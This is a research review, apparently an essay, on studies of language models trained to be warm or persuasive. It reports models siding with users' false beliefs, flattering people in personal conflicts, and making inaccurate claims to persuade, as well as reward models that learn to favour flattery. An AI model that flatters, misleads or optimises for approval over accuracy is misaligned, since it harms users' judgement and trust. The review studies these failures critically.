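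An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also made the effect of sadness look larger. It reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap, from 6.8 points to 11.9. The 6.8 matches a simple average of the four tests, while the 11.9 comes from a statistical model. The published paper compares 11.9 with the statistical model's figure for plain questions, 7.4, an increase of 60%.

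### What the controls rule out

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem. The results also make general damage from fine-tuning an unlikely explanation for the lower accuracy of the four larger models. These models may still have had the knowledge to answer correctly but used it less reliably in conversation.

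Answer length explains very little of the rise in errors. The warm models wrote 734 characters on average and the original models 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong, but the average rise in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o to sound "cold", using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself explain the warm models' lower accuracy.

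The cold-trained models are an imperfect control, because cold replies also differ from ordinary ones, and learning to be direct might improve accuracy enough to hide some damage from the training itself. The GPT-4o comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate, which changes a model less. Fine-tuning the same models on the original, unrewritten replies would have been a better test.

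Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. Accuracy still fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs, but the drops were generally smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the whole explanation.

None of these controls tests whether GPT-4o preserved the facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set, or about 220 replies, could plausibly have changed in substance. The warm models might then have learned to soften facts directly from their training examples.

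### What fine-tuning does without a change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on smaller models. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned three models on each of three versions: the original replies, warm rewrites, and rewrites whose tone depended on the topic.

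The table shows the average change in accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, calculated from rounded scores. It leaves out the fourth test because Shi and colleagues scored it for honesty instead of accuracy.

| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone fitted to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
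| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which ask single factual questions. A newer model may also pick up weaknesses by imitating these replies, which came from an old version of ChatGPT.

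This seriously challenges the idea that warmth itself makes models less accurate, but it doesn't explain the cold models' results. If training on ShareGPT always lowered accuracy by about 6 points, the cold versions of Qwen and GPT-4o should have become less accurate, but they stayed close to the originals. For that to happen, the cold wording would have had to offset the loss almost exactly in both models.

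The two results may differ because small models are easier to damage. The cold control used Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, while Shi's models all had around 8 billion parameters and were trained on about ten times as many conversations. The small Llama was also the only one of the original five models to lose general knowledge. I suspect that plain fine-tuning explains much of the loss in small models and that warmth explains more of it in larger ones. Training the larger models on the unrewritten replies could easily test this.

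Shi's experiment provides less evidence about false beliefs, because the original models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time on its sycophancy test, leaving little room for warmth to make them worse.

### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people often have to choose between being kind and candid, and tell white lies or soften bad news to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing would then learn that warm phrases tend to appear alongside agreement, so training it to use more of these phrases would also make it agree more. Second, the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness, which would teach the model to put the relationship ahead of correctness when they conflict.

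The experiment didn't test either explanation, so neither is established. One way to separate them would be to repeat the warmth training on a model that had never learned from human ratings. If that model lost as much accuracy, the raters couldn't be the main cause.

Some evidence suggests that models represent warmth and agreement in related ways. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, for patterns of internal activity that correspond to each trait. When they suppressed the sycophancy pattern, the model's sycophancy score fell from 85% to 46% and its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%.

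They then adjusted the two patterns mathematically so that changing one had less effect on the other. When they pushed sycophancy down and warmth up, the model scored 51.5% for sycophancy and 43% for warmth, compared with 30% for warmth without the adjustment. So the traits were partly separable, even in this old model. Pushing warmth up alone didn't increase sycophancy, though sycophancy was already high at 85%.

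The link also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open models with personas of varying agreeableness and found that more agreeable personas went with more sycophancy in nine of them. Of the other four, one was sycophantic every time, and another, GPT-OSS 20B, was less sycophantic when its persona was more agreeable. If human writing made the link unavoidable, we would expect fewer exceptions.

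### What the loss would cost users

A loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of a style that users trust more. In the invented example from the first section, where the model was right 80% of the time, a warm style raised the share of the user's final answers that were right from 72% to 76.4%.

If training for warmth also lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 73%, about the average loss that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, the user gets the right answer 70.9% of the time (0.73 × 0.92 + 0.27 × 0.35 × 0.4). That is slightly less often than with the neutral model, because the lower accuracy subtracts 5.5 points and readier acceptance added only 4.4.

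The result depends on how much accuracy falls. If warmth lowered accuracy by 5 points, roughly the rise in errors on TriviaQA, the user would be right 72.5% of the time with the warm model, slightly more often than with the neutral one. If it lowered accuracy by 12 points, as it did for sad users, the user would be right only 67% of the time. If the critics are right that tone itself barely lowers accuracy, most of the original gain would remain.

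A user who states a false belief is probably worse off than this calculation suggests. It assumes that people accept 65% of the warm model's wrong answers, but they may accept more when they already believe the answer.

### Attempts to keep a warm model accurate

The training examples seem to matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, with all the replies rewritten to sound warm. On the three tests in the table above, accuracy fell by only about half a point on average. That is encouraging, but practice on similar questions may have offset a loss from warmth. This time there was also no version with the original tone for comparison.

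The warm models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on an honesty test, which establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. The researchers also tried matching the tone to the topic, with firm replies to false beliefs, professional replies to medical questions and warm replies to people who needed support. Scores then changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller changes could be chance. The evidence on honesty is mixed, because after the ShareGPT training, warm models had been more honest than models trained on the original replies.

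A system prompt can apply the same idea without any training. GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62% when the prompt asked for warmth everywhere. It scored highest on this test when the prompt asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones. Llama 3.1 8B's results were less predictable. Asking for warmth everywhere raised its score on maths problems from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning, so developers would need to test such a prompt on each model and task.

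Another approach is to have the model settle its answer before choosing its words. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users judged to be in the wrong. They wanted more receptive replies, meaning ones that acknowledge the other person's view and look for common ground while still disagreeing. Asking models to be more receptive could make them more deferential. But when each model was first anchored to the judgement it had reached independently, its replies became much more receptive without giving way more often.

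Rewriting a finished answer also worked well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra made human comments much more receptive and kept their verdict 97.9% of the time. In a separate comparison, 200 people rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, but rewrites of models' replies only 0.13 points higher. Receptiveness isn't quite the same as warmth, and a moral verdict is simpler to preserve than a detailed medical explanation. Even so, a developer could have a model work out its answer in a neutral style, then check that a warmer rewrite makes the same claims.

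Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together during training, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they didn't try either. In a small trial, Shi and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its replies, and focused the reward on empathy. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and sticking to its beliefs, which is a reason to include accuracy in the reward.

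### Whether the result applies to current models

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs. Their prompts were also artificial, since few people say they feel sad, state a false belief and ask a trivia question in the same message. On the other hand, they trained on ordinary conversations, and a companion app might train on far more intimate ones. Small developers may keep using this kind of simple fine-tuning because it is cheap and easy.

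OpenAI has reported making a model friendlier without making it more sycophantic. It had some reason to check, because it had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update that its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described as noticeably more sycophantic. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 with small touches such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The change was deliberately subtle, and the announcement didn't mention factual accuracy.

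A user's sadness can make a model less critical even if the model wasn't specially trained to be warm. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a person's behaviour, and then showed them the same account as a message from the user. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of the critical judgements disappeared, partly because only the first prompt explicitly asked for a judgement. But most models withheld even more criticism when the only change to the prompt was to add that the user had been feeling sad, lonely or distressed. They often avoided taking a position instead of openly agreeing.

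Shi and colleagues found a less consistent pattern on questions with checkable answers. Adding emotional sentences usually made models worse at medical reasoning but more likely to stick to their beliefs. The warm versions weren't consistently more sensitive to emotion than the originals, so the large effect of sadness may depend on the model or on how the user expresses sadness.

Leading models still have trouble being both warm and accurate in longer conversations. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings, so kindness alone did not count as sycophancy. The models tended to give in, and when told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive instead. The researchers made the scenarios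 difficult on purpose, favouring ones that another model had already failed. The results therefore show that the conflict persists in current models, but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

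## Political persuasion with more factual claims and fewer true ones

Persuasiveness, like warmth, can make a model less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a model good at changing political opinions. The most persuasive models made more factual claims than the others, but a smaller share of their claims was accurate. The three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions. The newest models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

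Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members chatted about topics such as cats or office work instead. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for people's initial opinions. An effect of 10 points means that people's agreement was, on average, 10 points higher than it would have been without the persuasive conversation.

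A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

### What made models more persuasive

Persuasion post-training is further training that aims to make a finished model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. Fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference. For the second method, they trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

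According to the abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting raised it by up to 27%. These are relative gains, and the table gives them in points.

| What changed | Effect before the change, in points | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with the small Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, average for two open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
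| Reward model, average for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The 51% figure comes from the weakest model that received this training, which became about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That is worrying because anyone can run such a small model on a laptop. But the same method added very little to the persuasiveness of commercial models.

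The estimate for computing power comes from a line fitted across all the models. Among commercial models alone, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness, and the developer's ordinary training seemed to matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

Personalisation meant giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes details such as age and party. Tailored arguments had a much larger effect in the stock-ranking experiment with GPT-5.4, so the small effect here may not apply to every kind of decision.

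### Facts against stories and moral appeals

In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. One was a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the table compares the other seven with it. The claim counts come from the third experiment.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Effect compared with the basic prompt, in points | Factual claims per conversation |
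|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Any combination of the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Signs that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | Nothing specific | | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and vivid narratives | 0.0 | 6.9 |
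| Moral reframing | Appeals to the person's own moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening to the person's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Storytelling, the most emotional strategy, worked no better than the basic prompt, and moral reframing and deep canvassing worked worse. This doesn't show that these strategies work poorly when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI may be at a disadvantage in using them if people see it as less empathic than a human. Deep canvassing also takes up part of a short conversation with listening.

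Across the prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

But the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. The social norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was no more persuasive. The researchers also never varied the number of claims alone, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer and better argued.

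A factual claim is part of what an answer asserts, so adding claims changes more than style. For a reader who can't check them, though, a large number of claims can work much like a confident tone. Here is an invented example, with invented figures:

> Cycling rose by 48% and injuries fell by a fifth in cities that built protected bike lanes. A mile of lane costs £1.5 million, compared with £40 million for a mile of road. Shops along the new routes sold 11% more.

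This takes a few seconds to read and sounds well researched, but checking its five claims could take an afternoon.

### How accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

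The share was lower when the prompt asked for information. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for all other prompts and the second is for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect, in points | Agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot", out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 | 66 → 72 |
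| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 | 71 → 80 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 | 67 → 79 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 | 66 → 75 |

With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell even though their number rose. The newer GPT-4o made roughly 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation with other prompts, and roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate ones with the information prompt.

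The reward model also lowered the share of the two Llama models' claims that were accurate, but only by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. This combination would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

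### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The false claims may themselves have persuaded people, or they may have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

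They also compared conditions that differed in how many accurate and inaccurate claims they contained. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01. This suggests that the false claims were a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion, although the conditions also differed in other ways. For instance, Grok-3 made the most false claims, but it may have been less persuasive than GPT-4.5 for an unrelated reason.

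On most policy questions, both sides have true facts to use, so a model can usually argue either side without false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case by asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and having GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In one experiment, the model could say anything, and in another, it had instructions to use only accurate arguments.

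| GPT-4o's instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it | Accuracy of its claims for the theory, out of 100 | Accuracy of its claims against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rule | +11.9 points | −12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

Without the accuracy rule, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. With the rule, it made almost as many checkable claims per conversation (12.0 instead of 12.6), but its arguments for the theories lost more than 60% of their effect. False claims therefore seem to contribute a good deal to persuasion when the conclusion is false. The rule may also have made the model argue less forcefully for the theories, which could explain part of the drop.

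### Is persuasion by information good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that models persuaded people with evidence and argument, while psychological techniques and personalisation had little effect. He thinks that if people respond to reasons, the side with the better case should have an advantage. He compares models to books, which can also be full of lies without giving their authors control over readers. People also hear from the other side, and he expects them to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

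In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguments against a conspiracy theory changed beliefs by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favor of one. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had heard the case for the theory believed it less than they had at the start.

But responding to reasons protects people only if they respond more to good ones. In the British experiments, people felt they had learned more when the model was given the information prompt, even when accuracy fell sharply. With Grok-3, their ratings rose from 66 to 75 as the share of accurate claims fell from 73% to 45%. They did hear more true claims, so the feeling wasn't baseless, but it didn't alert them to the false ones.

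The conspiracy experiment is harder to reconcile with Stafford's view. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and as containing more new information, although their claims were less accurate. An invented fact is likely to be new to the listener. People may also have liked hearing support for an idea they already found plausible.

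Stafford seems right that models persuade mainly with what looks like evidence. Whether this favours the truth depends on people being able to check the evidence or hear a good reply to it. Similarly, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's exam answers but no better at telling which answers were correct.

### Models against paid persuaders in a quiz

A quiz with known answers can show whether people resist bad arguments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, first reported by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025). Participants answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and future events, and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a person who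 earned money for convincing them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

| Persuader | Right answers when it argued for the truth | Right answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for a wrong one. The exact size of these effects is a little uncertain, because Liu and colleagues also report that people chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right, which should equal the 82.4% in the table.

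Claude's true arguments raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its false arguments lowered it by 15.1. Working alone, people would have got about 30% of the questions wrong, so they had less room to improve than to get worse. The true arguments removed about two-fifths of those errors, while the false ones turned about a fifth of the answers people would have got right into wrong ones. By this measure, people resisted false arguments somewhat better than true ones. But a persuader with these effects would still have to be right more than 55% of the time to do more good than harm.

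On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and afterwards they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. People who resisted a human persuader in the same way hardly changed how often they followed that person.

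This supports Stafford's prediction that unreliable models will lose trust. But participants could catch Claude because they already knew some of the answers, and the researchers had warned them that their partner might not be helpful. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback followed a reliably wrong adviser about as often as a reliably right one. Someone who reads 25 claims about rail funding may not know enough to recognize any of the false ones.

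### Confident wording in the quiz

The later version of the paper adds an experiment with DeepSeek v3 and an analysis of how the persuaders wrote. On trivia and misconceptions, DeepSeek was no better than the human persuaders at arguing for right answers, but it was better at arguing for wrong ones. People chose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 28.2% of the time when a human did. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude.

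Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". When Liu and colleagues analysed five features of the wording together, only the use of these words helped to explain Claude's advantage, accounting for about 1.4 of the roughly 8 points.

Nobody assigned these words at random, so they may only be a sign of something else in Claude's messages that persuaded people. DeepSeek used them even more often but was less persuasive overall. Confident wording probably helped a little, but most of Claude's advantage is unexplained.

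### Experiments with newer models

Models have become more persuasive since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 with several groups of people. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. In the first experiment, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

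The AI's replies were also longer and faster, averaging 294 words and appearing almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They then made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation but were not detectably more persuasive. This is unsurprising if each claim adds about 0.3 points, because the extra claims would add only about half a point.

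When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its 4.1-point lead over the trained debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that the AI won by delivering more material, and that its sentences were no more persuasive than a debater's. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more, or whether factual claims matter more than other text.

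The AI also raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did in text conversations. But in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who talked to an AI gave no more than others.

Prompting a model to give information doesn't always make it more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. In two experiments with 19,145 people, the models argued about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The prompt made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but made the GPT models much less persuasive. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17 percentage points without the prompt and by 13 with it. Newer models may already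 offer plenty of facts without being asked, but that wouldn't explain why the prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models persuaded more people than campaign advertisements did. On tuition, the models increased support by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video advertisement. But the video lasted at most a minute, and campaigns may find it much easier to show people a short video than to get them to chat with a bot. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, most persuasion experiments have dealt with public policy and drawn their participants from the US and UK, so the results may differ elsewhere.

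Developers can limit some of this persuasion. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request by Costello and colleagues to promote a conspiracy theory. Refusal is a poor response to ordinary political questions, though, because people can reasonably argue for either side. The models in Chen's first experiment always agreed to argue. An instruction to use only accurate claims looks more useful for such questions, but whoever deploys the model, such as a campaign, can leave it out.

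## Flattering advice that users preferred and trusted

In the political experiments, models tried to change people's minds, but a model can also mislead people by telling them they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models side with users, then tested how such advice affects people who have fallen out with someone. Compared with people who got critical advice, those who got flattering advice felt surer that they were right, were less willing to make amends, and trusted the adviser more. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, all much weaker than the best of late 2026.

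Most earlier research measured sycophancy as agreement with a false claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. For example, it might answer "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

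### How often models took the user's side

| What users wrote | Messages | Humans affirmed the action | Models affirmed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | No human figure | 47% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit posts, whose author had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that parks omit bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

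The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points, since the gaps in the first two rows are 48 and 51 points, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from the 0% in the second row.

The 0% also partly reflects how the researchers chose the posts. They took only posts where Reddit's verdict went against the author, and a new group of people would probably side with a few of those authors. Cheng and colleagues report that their result holds with other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers.

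The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear position. On the advice questions, the median model took a clear position only 885 times out of 3,027. When models did take a position, it was usually favourable.

### What the advice did to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with Reddit. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or challenged them.

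The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after affirming advice than after critical advice, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, with tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with the named source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
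| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people's average belief that they were in the right was about 5.2 after affirming advice and 4.2 after critical advice. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after affirming advice.

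If we accept Reddit's verdicts on the imagined conflicts, people put more trust in the adviser that was wrong, which is the opposite of calibrated trust. The live chat is more realistic, but participants discussed their own conflicts and nobody knows who was at fault in those, so some of them may have been right to feel more certain.

Every participant got either affirmation or criticism, so we can't tell how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral adviser because people often read neutral replies as approval. A group that got no advice would have helped separate the two effects.

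People didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they rated the affirming and critical models as equally objective. The models rarely said outright that a user was right, and often used measured, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

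The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, much as the cheerful financial adviser tended to leave out a stock's drawbacks.

### Separating affirmation from warmth

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied what the reply said about the user's behaviour separately from its tone. The invented example below shows the four combinations for a user who was tired and skipped a friend's birthday dinner without telling her.

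| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms the user | Staying at home was a reasonable decision, given your fatigue. | Oh, you must have been exhausted! You were so right to look after yourself 💛 |
| Criticises the user | Failing to tell your friend was inconsiderate. You should apologise. | I can tell how drained you were! But she was waiting for you, so I'd say sorry 💛 |

Affirmation raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points. Tone had no detectable effect on that belief or on their willingness to make amends, and a warm tone didn't detectably strengthen the effect of affirmation. Judging by the margins of error, the experiment could have missed an effect of tone smaller than about a third of a point, but that would still be small compared with the effect of affirmation.

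Tone did seem to affect one kind of trust. The estimates imply that affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points in a neutral tone and by almost nothing in a warm one, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. If it is real, people may have recognised warm affirmation as flattery and mistaken neutral affirmation for impartial judgement.

Developers can't fix this problem by making a model sound plainer, because social sycophancy, as defined here, lies in what the answer asserts. Training for a warm style can increase it, but developers would need to change the advice itself. Even simple instructions can help. Stanford reports that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. The model can still sound friendly, since criticism seems to work about as well in a warm tone as in a neutral one.

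In the second experiment, the affirming reply affected participants' judgement of the conflict about as much whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Those who believed a person had written it trusted it more, especially its integrity.

### How approval becomes training

People's preference for flattery matters more because developers train models on what people prefer. The usual process has four steps:

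1. The developer fine-tunes a model on examples of good replies.
2. People compare pairs of replies, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements and give each reply a score.
4. The first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This step is reinforcement learning.

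In step 3, developers commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score flattery about 0.4 points higher, because a 0.4-point difference corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards the higher score in every conversation, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model without anyone intending it.

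Reward models can become biased towards certain formatting in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* found biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis, and reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant bias. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges' evaluations more accurate, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

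### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

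To see how a new signal can do this, suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on user approval.

| Weight given to user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

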